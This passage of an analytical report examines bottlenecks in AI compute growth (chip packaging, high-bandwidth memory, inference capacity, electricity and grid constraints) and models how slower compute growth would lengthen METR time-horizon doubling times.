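TSMC also dominates packaging, with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company could not fully satisfy demand, despite large additions every year.

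Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now makes them at 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC plans packages of 14 times that area for 2028, with room for up to 20 stacks of memory. Each wafer will then hold fewer packages, though each package will do more work. Some customers could turn to Intel, which offers a rival packaging method.

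Packaging has responded better to investment than any other production step, but the shortage has continued despite a fivefold expansion. Packaging therefore offers the clearest support, though only partial, for the view that high prices end shortages.

### The memory shortage

Memory is the harder problem. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Their HBM sales rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% to 63%.

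HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, so memory makers could increase HBM output quickly by switching existing DRAM lines to it. Other customers, such as buyers of cheap laptops, have faced higher prices because AI developers outbid them for memory. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) cites forecasts from the research firm Gartner that the combined price of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of 2026, and that PC shipments would fall 10.4% and smartphone shipments 8.4%.

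Memory makers are adding several new plants. SK Hynix should finish a factory in Yongin, South Korea, in February 2027 and an HBM packaging plant in Cheongju at the end of that year. Samsung expects mass production at its fourth Pyeongtaek factory in 2027 or later and at its fifth in 2028 or later. Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima should start producing in 2028. Production takes time to ramp up, so plants won't reach full output as soon as they are built.

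Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by about two years. In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, said it would last until around 2030. He said the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years. In July SK Hynix expected the shortage to peak in 2027 and continue through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). The company repeated the 2030 date in October, after record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026).

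A company that earns this much from a shortage has reasons to predict a long one, since worried customers sign longer contracts. *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027* (Chee, 2026) cites an analyst at Counterpoint Research who expects supply and demand to return to normal in 2028. A rally in memory stocks stalled because investors feared a glut, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026).

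The 60% in Chee's headline comes from a Nikkei Asia report, which also found that output had to grow 12% a year to close the gap but would grow only 7.5% on current plans. Two years of growth at 7.5% instead of 12% would leave supply about 8% short, not the 40% the headline implies. The 60% and the growth rates probably describe different markets, since Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* applies the 60% to HBM alone. Unmet demand for HBM is also partly overstated, because buyers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they need.

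The dates for new plants suggest that the memory shortage will end in 2028 at the earliest, and plausibly in 2030 if AI spending keeps growing. But the shortage could also end because AI companies buy less. Cheap memory in 2028 might therefore mean either that new factories are about to speed AI up or that AI investment has already slumped.

It is harder to say how much the shortage will slow the supply of AI chips. MegaObzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже* relays Business Times figures that put Samsung's HBM output at 12 billion gigabits in 2026 and 20 billion in 2027, and SK Hynix's at 18 billion and 24 billion. (The article gives the unit as gigabytes, probably by mistake, but the growth rate is the same.) Their combined output would grow 47%. If AI computing power is to grow 2.5-fold in 2027, chips will need about 1.7 times as much computing power per gigabit of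 memory as before, unless Micron supplies much of the missing memory. Designers can build such chips, but long agent sessions would suffer most because they depend heavily on memory. These output figures are secondhand, so they suggest a slowdown in 2027 without establishing one.

### How fast capacity is growing

Doubling every nine months means 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia, for example, had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments from the second quarter to the third, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

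The world's total stock of AI computing power has been growing a bit faster than this, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. When yearly additions grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate, so its growth should slow to about 2.5-fold a year unless sales speed up again. The slowdown seems to be happening, since Epoch AI's latest one-year figure is 2.6-fold.

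Computing power at the largest single sites has grown faster than the total. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. A large site makes it easier to train one very large model, because its chips can exchange data quickly.

Epoch AI's list of planned sites suggests that this record will grow more slowly for a while. The list had xAI's Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million in July 2026, then no new record for 15 months. A Google site would reach 2 million in October 2027, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. The seven-month trend would put the record at about 5 million by then, so the planned sites are only three or four months behind it. The gap could be smaller if another company builds a site that isn't on the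 list, or larger if construction slips, as it often does.

### The 2024 forecast, two years on

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined how far power, chips, data and latency could limit the size of training runs. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second.

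| Limit | Largest training run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, spread over many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency limits training because each step has to pass through all the model's layers in order, and extra chips don't shorten that wait. This limit starts to matter only at 15 times the size of the run in question.

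#### Chips

An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 20 million of them running at 40% of that speed would finish a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run in about five months. Epoch AI assumed that one lab could get at most about a fifth of the world's chips, so the world would need around 100 million H100s.

The chips will probably be available early. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027.

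Most of the assumptions behind the estimate have turned out too cautious:

| Assumption in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Packaging capacity grows 30–100% a year | It grew about 160% in 2024 and 85% in 2025 |
| HBM grows 45–60% a year | Sales revenue grew 94% in 2025 |
| Advanced wafer output grows 5–20% a year | TSMC went from about 2.2 million a year in early 2024 to about 3 million for 2025 |
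| About 20% of advanced wafers go to data center chips | About 12% in 2025, so there is room left |

Epoch AI made the two estimates in the wafer row by different methods, so the growth between them is less certain than it looks. Some of the growth in HBM revenue comes from higher prices rather than more memory.

The assumption about how labs divide their chips has been much less accurate. Epoch AI expected about 80% of a lab's compute to be available for training. OpenAI spent nearly three quarters of its 2024 compute budget on research and development, but final training runs took only about 7% of the total. A lab that divided its compute this way would need more than ten times as many chips as Epoch AI assumed to do the same run in five months. So a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP could be possible in 2028 but not happen because the lab prefers to use its chips for experiments and customers.

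The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The target is 400 times larger, and if training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run will reach it in late 2029. Training therefore appears to be about on schedule, but outsiders can't be sure because developers have published little about the size of their biggest models since early 2025.

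#### Data

In 2024 the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion. To get the best model from a given amount of compute, developers increase model size and data in proportion, so 30 times more data means a model 30 times larger and 900 times the compute. The whole indexed web would therefore be enough for a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the target. Epoch AI expected images and video to supply the rest of the data.

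Text has become scarce sooner than the study suggested. The study estimated that AI developers would run out of public text in 2029, then about five years away, but Epoch AI's later work found this could happen before 2027. Still, a lack of data doesn't seem to be holding the leading labs back, and METR saw no sign that it soon would at Anthropic.

One reason may be synthetic data, which the study left out of its main estimate. For a programming problem, a model can write many solutions, and the developer can test them with a program and train on those that pass. This works because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The method also takes compute. In the study's example, a model that reasons step by step takes ten times as much compute to run, and its answers are as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. A shortage of text therefore increases demand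 for chips. Where no program can check the answers, people or other models have to judge their quality, so synthetic data may not work as well.

### The shortage of inference compute

Most customers who complain about a shortage want to run models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world could produce for them, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million chips of two recent types, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The calculation assumes that all of these chips run Kimi K2.6 and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. The speed of each 72-chip rack is again limited by the slower of arithmetic and data movement. Epoch AI then compares the results with 111 real test runs of a nearly identical model, in which the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory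 speed. Correcting for this lowers the estimated output of a rack from over 600,000 tokens a second to about 400,000.

The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it replies:

| Tokens read per 1,000 tokens written | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million |

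Demand is harder to measure. Epoch AI looked at the heaviest users it could find, engineers at Apple and staff at Meta. It estimated that if every software developer who uses AI daily used it that much, they would together use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily handle that for short requests. For long agent sessions, they might have capacity to spare or might supply only an eighth of the tokens needed.

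The growth rates matter more than these levels. Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year. Google's token traffic had been growing about tenfold a year, and so, by one estimate, had the traffic of all providers combined. If these rates continue, the ratio of demand to supply will roughly triple each year, so even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months.

But the tenfold figure is a weak basis for a forecast. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the traffic goes to small, cheap models. Falling prices caused part of the growth, and a shortage would raise prices and slow that growth. The comparison also holds the model fixed, although small models soon match last year's large ones. Epoch AI's supply estimate left out 60% of the world's computing power, but it also assumed that none of the chips it counted were being used for training or research. Frontier models such as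 GPT-5.5 are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same chips would serve fewer tokens.

Newer data make supply look better. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. More chips explain the 2.6-fold growth, and the remaining factor of 1.8 must come from getting more agent work out of each unit of computing power, for example through faster memory and better software. This also suggests that the memory shortage had not yet held agents back. If demand still grows tenfold a year, it now outgrows supply by a factor of 2.2 a year, so the shortage worsens more slowly.

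A shortage of this kind mostly hurts customers, since a lab can reserve its best models for its own researchers.

### Why the leaders can keep growing

A lab's growth depends on the world's supply of chips and the lab's share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even with the labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably under half. The rest served smaller developers, open models, image and video generation, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

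This leaves the leaders a lot to take over. Suppose they start with a quarter of the total and grow fourfold a year, while the total grows 2.5-fold. Their share is then multiplied by 1.6 each year: 40% after one year, 64% after two, and all of it after just under three. For other growth rates, the time until they would need everything is:

| Growth of the leading labs | World total grows 2.5x a year | World total grows 3x a year |
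|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 7.6 years | never |
| 4x a year | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 5x a year | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |

Counting from the end of 2025, the three leading labs reach their limit at the end of 2028 in the central case. In practice they will have to slow down sooner, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power and need much of it for their own products, although Google also rents chips to Anthropic. If the three labs can't get more than 60% of the total, they reach their limit near the end of 2027.

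But the labs may not grow that fast. OpenAI expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold, and its computing power perhaps 3.3-fold. At that rate, three labs with a quarter of all computing power would take about five years to be using all of it.

Once the leading labs can no longer expand by taking chips that would otherwise go to other users, their computing power would still grow 2.5-fold a year, or less if memory or wafers run short. That slowdown would do almost nothing about dangerous systems that arrive before 2028, because the labs can keep expanding this way until then.

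## Can enough electricity be supplied in time?

AI developers have so far found enough electricity for their largest data centers, often by installing their own generators. But a large gas turbine ordered today may not arrive until the early 2030s, and connecting a new power plant to the American grid takes more than four years. If AI computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, limited electricity supply could start to slow that growth in 2027 or 2028.

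### How much power AI needs

Forecasts of AI's electricity use come in two units. A gigawatt (GW) measures how fast a site draws electricity, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the total it uses over time. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours.

The world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that they will use 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI sites responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That total would be about 3% of the world's electricity.

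Spread evenly over the year, 485 TWh is 55 GW, but the world's data centers have a capacity of about 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The gap exists partly because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often request a bigger grid connection than they need at first. The grid must still be able to meet peak demand, so a region can have plenty of electricity over the year but be unable to connect a new site because its lines and power plants are fully used on the hottest afternoons.

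Supplying power to train a single large model is a special problem because training is easiest to do in one place. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. The largest runs in 2025 drew a little over 0.1 GW. The power a run needs is its total compute divided by the chips' energy efficiency and by the length of the run. Epoch AI expects compute to grow four- to fivefold a year, efficiency by about 40% and run length by 10–20%. At the middle values, power grows by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, each year.

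This is a forecast of demand, and Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power. The upper end also assumes that developers keep putting a large share of their chips into one run, though that share has been falling.

Forecasts of how much power AI will need in the United States vary. In July 2025 Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, while Epoch AI forecasts 30 to 80 GW in 2030. Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) cites an estimate from the research firm BloombergNEF that data centers of all kinds will use about 12% of American electricity in 2030.

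### Why new power takes years

Several waits can hold up a data center. The turbine figures below come from The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, the transformer figure from the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*, and the grid figure from the magazine Works in Progress:

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | More than 5 years |
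| Smaller gas turbine | 1.5–3 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Grid connection for a new US power plant | 4.6 years (median) |

#### Grid connections

Before a grid operator connects a power plant or a data center, it studies how the connection would change the flow of power and whether the grid needs upgrades. Operators have a large backlog of these studies. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months more recently.

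Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects were stuck in such queues in early 2026, according to an IEA report described in WAM's *IEA: Global electricity demand to surge by 2030* (2026). The total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centers. The IEA thinks that up to 1,600 GW could connect fairly soon if operators used existing lines better and allowed more flexible connections. New lines take much longer; one American transmission line needed approval from 1,700 landowners.

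#### Gas turbines

Many developers want gas plants because they run day and night and don't have to wait for a grid connection. In 2025 customers ordered about 100 GW of gas turbines, over 70% more than the year before. Factories can make only 60–70 GW a year, according to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. The article quotes an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, who says American buyers now wait six years on average.

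Turbine makers' order books are consistent with such waits. GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, had a backlog of 116 GW in July and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By November it expected to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*). Those orders would take more than five years to build at the 24 GW a year the company plans to reach by 2028. Its German rival Siemens Energy has a backlog of nearly 70 GW and quotes waits of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

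High prices are increasing the supply of gas turbines, as the incentive argument implies, but slowly. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. The three big manufacturers are all expanding, and the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). Analysts at the bank Jefferies expect world manufacturing capacity to reach 87 GW a year in 2028 and 111 GW in 2030, still short of the 129 GW a year they think customers will want. Wood Mackenzie predicted in February that waits would start to fall by 2027. Even if it is right, a turbine ordered in 2027 would probably arrive after 2030.

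Like TSMC, the manufacturers fear a glut, so they are mostly expanding existing factories instead of building new ones.

#### Permits and local opposition

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first American state to stop construction of large new data centers, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). The state will issue no new discretionary permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more until it has written environmental standards, though it exempts applications that were already complete. The governor's office expects the standards to take up to a year, but the order itself has no end date, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*.

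Maine's legislature had passed a similar freeze earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. By July at least 14 states had introduced or considered restrictions, and more than 100 municipalities had adopted or considered moratoria. Towns and counties have enacted most of the restrictions so far, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026).

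The opposition is broad. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, only one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of data center construction, and most would oppose a site in their own community. Many blame data centers for higher electricity bills, though the IEA has not yet found a clear relationship between the two. Bills could fall if a new site uses spare capacity and pays its share of the costs, and rise if other customers have to help pay for grid upgrades.

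New York's freeze alone will hardly affect the supply of AI computing power. More than 12 GW of large projects were waiting for a grid connection there, but developers can go elsewhere, and the data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that they probably will. A freeze in a state such as Texas or Virginia would matter much more.

### The case that power will not stop AI

The best-known argument against a power bottleneck is Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). Epoch AI argues that American power capacity has barely grown for decades because Americans didn't need more, though many people take the slow growth as proof that the country can't build. If regulation had held back supply that people wanted, electricity should have become expensive, but its inflation-adjusted price has hardly changed in twenty years.

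Epoch AI assumes that AI will need 100 GW in the United States by 2030. That is about 10% of the country's peak capacity, which would have to grow by 2–3% a year, a rate last reached around the 1980s. Epoch AI expects developers to meet this demand by combining several power sources, and concludes that power shortages will add months rather than years to construction times.

#### What expensive power costs

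AI companies can afford to pay far more for electricity than other customers do. Take a site that draws one gigawatt all year at $60 per megawatt-hour. Its 8.76 TWh cost about $0.53 billion. If its equipment cost $40 billion and the company writes it off over five years, the equipment costs $8 billion a year. Doubling the price of power then raises the yearly total from $8.53 billion to $9.05 billion, or by 6%. The result changes only a little with Epoch AI's lower figure of $30 billion per gigawatt:

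| Cost of equipment for one gigawatt | Rise in yearly cost if power doubles in price | Rise if power triples in price |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 6% | 12% |
| $30 billion | 8% | 16% |

Delay costs a company far more than electricity does. If $40 billion of chips sit unused for a month, the owner loses about $0.67 billion of their value, more than a year of electricity would have cost. The company should therefore accept almost any price to get power sooner.

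The example leaves out interest, staff and the cost of the company's own power plant. It also assumes that the site always runs at full power, which overstates the cost of electricity. Its main weakness, though, is that offering more money doesn't shorten the overall wait. Grid operators don't sell places in the queue to the highest bidder, and a high bid for a turbine mostly moves one customer ahead of another. AI companies may well outbid utilities for turbines, but then a utility gets its turbine late, and the resulting shortage adds to local opposition.

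#### On-site gas

The fastest way to get power has been to generate it next to the data center. xAI rented gas turbines before its grid connection was ready, ran some before it had permits, and imported a power plant. Many developers use small turbines derived from jet engines. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that small turbines take 18–24 months from order to operation, and large plants 36–48 months. Small turbines can cost over 50% more and burn more fuel for the same output. In April 2026, the data center builder Crusoe ordered 13 small turbines with a combined output of 650 megawatts.

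Small turbines are becoming scarce too. A broker told cash.ch that two used 14.5-megawatt machines had sold for $12.5 million. New ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to deliver. Some sites now run more than 100 small turbines of different makes, but an analyst at the research firm Enverus doubts that the second-hand market can make up for much of the delay.

A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines in case one fails. The IEA estimates that on-site plants must be 30–70% larger than the demand they serve. New turbines cost $2–2.5 million per megawatt, according to cash.ch, so the turbines for a one-gigawatt site would cost $2.6–4.3 billion, or around a tenth of the cost of the equipment inside. An AI data center's demand can also jump by more than half its capacity within a second, which is hard for a power plant to match, so batteries have to absorb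 the swings.

Plans for on-site power are far ahead of construction. *The IEA Weighs in* reports 70 GW proposed, almost all in the United States, but only 5.6 GW under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centers by 2030. That would help, but it is far less than the 100 GW in Epoch AI's scenario.

#### Solar with batteries

Solar panels are plentiful. Even if the United States keeps installing them at the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, it will add 200 GW in five years. Panels produce nothing at night and little in bad weather, so Epoch AI counts that 200 GW as 40 GW of data center supply. A solar farm normally takes five to seven years to connect to the grid. A developer could avoid that wait by building panels, batteries and a small gas backup to power a single data center off the grid, which might take about two years.

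The main drawback of solar power is the land and extra equipment it needs. One gigawatt of panels covers around 30 square kilometers. Epoch AI estimates that a data center needs five times as much panel capacity as the steady power it uses, so one that needs a steady gigawatt would require about 150 square kilometers of panels, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. It would also need enough batteries to last the night. The American Southwest has the space. But when Epoch AI wrote, it knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar power, so nobody has tested the two-year estimate at that size.

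#### Using less at peak hours

The grid is built for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. A data center that agrees to use less electricity during the busiest hours could connect without new power plants. A Duke University study estimated that the American grid could take 76 GW of new data centers if they gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, through partial cuts over about 85 hours. Giving up 1% would make room for 126 GW. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the study's middle estimate of about 100 GW, which would also require no new transmission lines.

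This is the cheapest option by far. Losing 0.25% of the work done by $40 billion of chips costs about $20 million a year. It could also be the quickest option, since it needs a contract and some software rather than a factory. Google has agreed to such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee.

But the estimate depends on grid operators trusting data centers to cut their use on the hottest day of the year. Epoch AI warns that nobody has tried this at anything like 100 GW and that the study may be too optimistic. When PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed making such cuts mandatory if too few sites volunteered, technology companies and utilities objected. A national total can also hide local limits, because spare capacity in one state is of little use to a site in another.

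#### Training in several places

A developer that can't get 10 GW in one place could split a training run between sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a design for a 10 GW run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, each needing less than a gigawatt. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Splitting a run requires very fast data links and more complicated software, so Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

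Splitting a training run across sites avoids a local power shortage, which makes the 4–16 GW forecast less of an obstacle than it looks. But it doesn't reduce the total power the run needs. If every region is short, the developer will have to wait for power at every site.

Most other sources of electricity will arrive later. Data center companies have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Epoch AI thinks new kinds of geothermal plants could add 40 GW by 2035.

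### Is power already slowing AI down?

Construction has been fast at the largest sites. The IEA tracks 93 AI data centers by satellite, and their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. They should reach about 50 GW when complete. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, had only 0.3 GW running in April 2026, but six more sites were under construction, and Epoch AI projects over 9 GW by 2029. If power were already a severe limit, capacity should have grown much more slowly.

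On the other hand, the IEA finds that planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there can currently supply at peak, and that not all of them will be built. Some of the excess may be speculative, since a developer can apply in several places for one project. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI's Energy Bill Is Coming Due* blames the grid for 11 GW of announced capacity where construction hasn't started, a figure from the research firm Sightline Climate. That figure is weak evidence of a grid shortage, because projects can also stall for lack of customers or loans.

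The IEA's own forecast may be stronger evidence. Technology companies sharply increased their investment plans after its 2025 report, but in April 2026 the agency left its central projection for 2030 almost unchanged, at 950 TWh, saying that shortages had made faster growth less likely. The November figure of 1,000 TWh is only slightly higher.

AI data centers had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, and chips become 40% more efficient each year, AI's power needs will grow about 1.8-fold a year. They would pass 50 GW at the end of 2026, 95 GW at the end of 2027 and 500 GW in 2030. The IEA expects the world to add 120 GW of data centers by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI. That would bring AI to between 120 and 140 GW.

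The IEA's forecast is far below the chip trend. If the IEA is right, AI's power capacity will grow only about 1.3-fold a year, and its computing power about 1.9-fold. A hundredfold increase in computing power would then take around seven years instead of five. The gap would open in 2027, when following the chip trend would require adding more than 40 GW of AI power capacity.

There are two reasons not to put too much weight on this result. First, the IEA's forecast also reflects shortages of memory and chip packaging, so electricity would cause only part of the slowdown. Second, the result depends heavily on how fast computing power per unit of electricity improves. A gain of 40% a year fits the largest sites, where computing power has doubled every seven months and electrical capacity every ten. But the IEA found that AI-focused data centers used only 50% more electricity in 2025, while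 the world's AI computing power roughly tripled. That suggests efficiency doubled, though some of the new chips may not have been running yet. If efficiency does double every year, the IEA's forecast leaves enough electricity for computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI's "months, not years" estimate therefore seems right for a leading developer that ordered its turbines early or can take over somebody else's site, but it looks too optimistic for the industry after 2027. Epoch AI counted more than 200 GW of turbines that GE Vernova and Siemens could make by 2030. Customers, many of them utilities, have since reserved most of those turbines.

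### China and other countries

China builds power much faster than the United States. The IEA expects China to add about 2,600 TWh of yearly electricity demand by 2030, roughly what the European Union uses today, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. That would average about 520 TWh of new demand a year, more than all the world's data centers used in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that electricity use will grow 5.5% in China and nearly 2% in the United States in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centers in 2025 and told followers that people there regard energy as a "solved problem".

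Yet this has not given China more computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. China is short of good chips, and extra electricity only partly makes up for that by letting developers run larger numbers of less efficient ones. Its electricity supply would become a much bigger advantage if it could make or buy better chips while American developers were still waiting for turbines.

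American developers can also build abroad. Epoch AI's list of planned sites shows OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates growing from 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 to 2 million in January 2028, which would make it one of the largest in the world. Building in the Gulf carries risks, since the IEA reports attacks on data centers in conflict zones. But as long as some countries have spare power and welcome the investment, a shortage in Texas or Virginia will push some construction abroad, which will also change which governments can inspect what AI companies run.

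## If computing power grows more slowly, how much does AI progress slow?

Recent chip sales point to growth of about 2.5-fold a year in the world's AI computing power, and electricity shortages might hold it to 1.9-fold. Leading developers are used to three- or fourfold growth. The resulting delay in dangerous capabilities depends on how closely AI's abilities follow compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, conclude that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving one would halve the other.

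"Growth rate" here means the number of doublings a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice, so at half that growth rate it would only double once a year.

### From compute to time horizon

Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks. They found that the best AI's 50% time horizon, meaning how long a task takes people when the AI can complete it half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, which also grew at a steady exponential rate.

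Two steady trends can't show that one causes the other, especially since OpenAI's staff was growing steadily too. The causal claim comes from two equations. The first relates capability to compute and algorithms:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, and *A* is the factor by which algorithmic progress multiplies that compute. *A* × *C* is called effective compute. *F* can be any smooth function.

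The second equation describes where better methods come from:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*E* is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress more experiments bring, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve. The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 to describe research in general.

The proportionality follows in three steps:

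1. By the first equation, the time horizon's growth rate is γ × (growth rate of *C* + growth rate of *A*). Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by one percent.
2. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If *E* stopped growing, methods would improve more and more slowly, because each advance makes the next one harder. If *E* grows steadily, *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. At recent growth rates, this adjustment takes months.
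3. If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a lab's research compute, both grow as fast as the total. The time horizon's growth rate is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of research compute.

More compute therefore allows larger training runs and leads to better methods, so a slowdown in compute growth hurts both. The last step also requires γ to stay constant, which it does only if *F* is a power law. Whitfill and colleagues infer a constant γ from past trends, reasoning that if compute and time horizon both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too.

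They estimate γ at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. With those values, if compute grows fourfold each year, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured. If methods stayed fixed, each doubling would take 4.6 times as much compute.

Consider an AI that can do 16-hour tasks. To reach one-month tasks, which take a person about 167 working hours, its time horizon must double 3.4 times. If fourfold growth in compute goes with a seven-month doubling time, slower growth gives these waits:

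| Growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | From 16-hour to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 7 months | 24 months |
| 3x a year | 9 months | 30 months |
| 2.5x a year | 11 months | 36 months |
| 2x a year | 14 months | 47 months |

The chip trend of 2.5-fold growth would therefore add a year to this step, and halving the growth rate would add almost two.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

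If *F* is a power law, AI models that differ only in training compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Families built with other methods should have lines of the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores.

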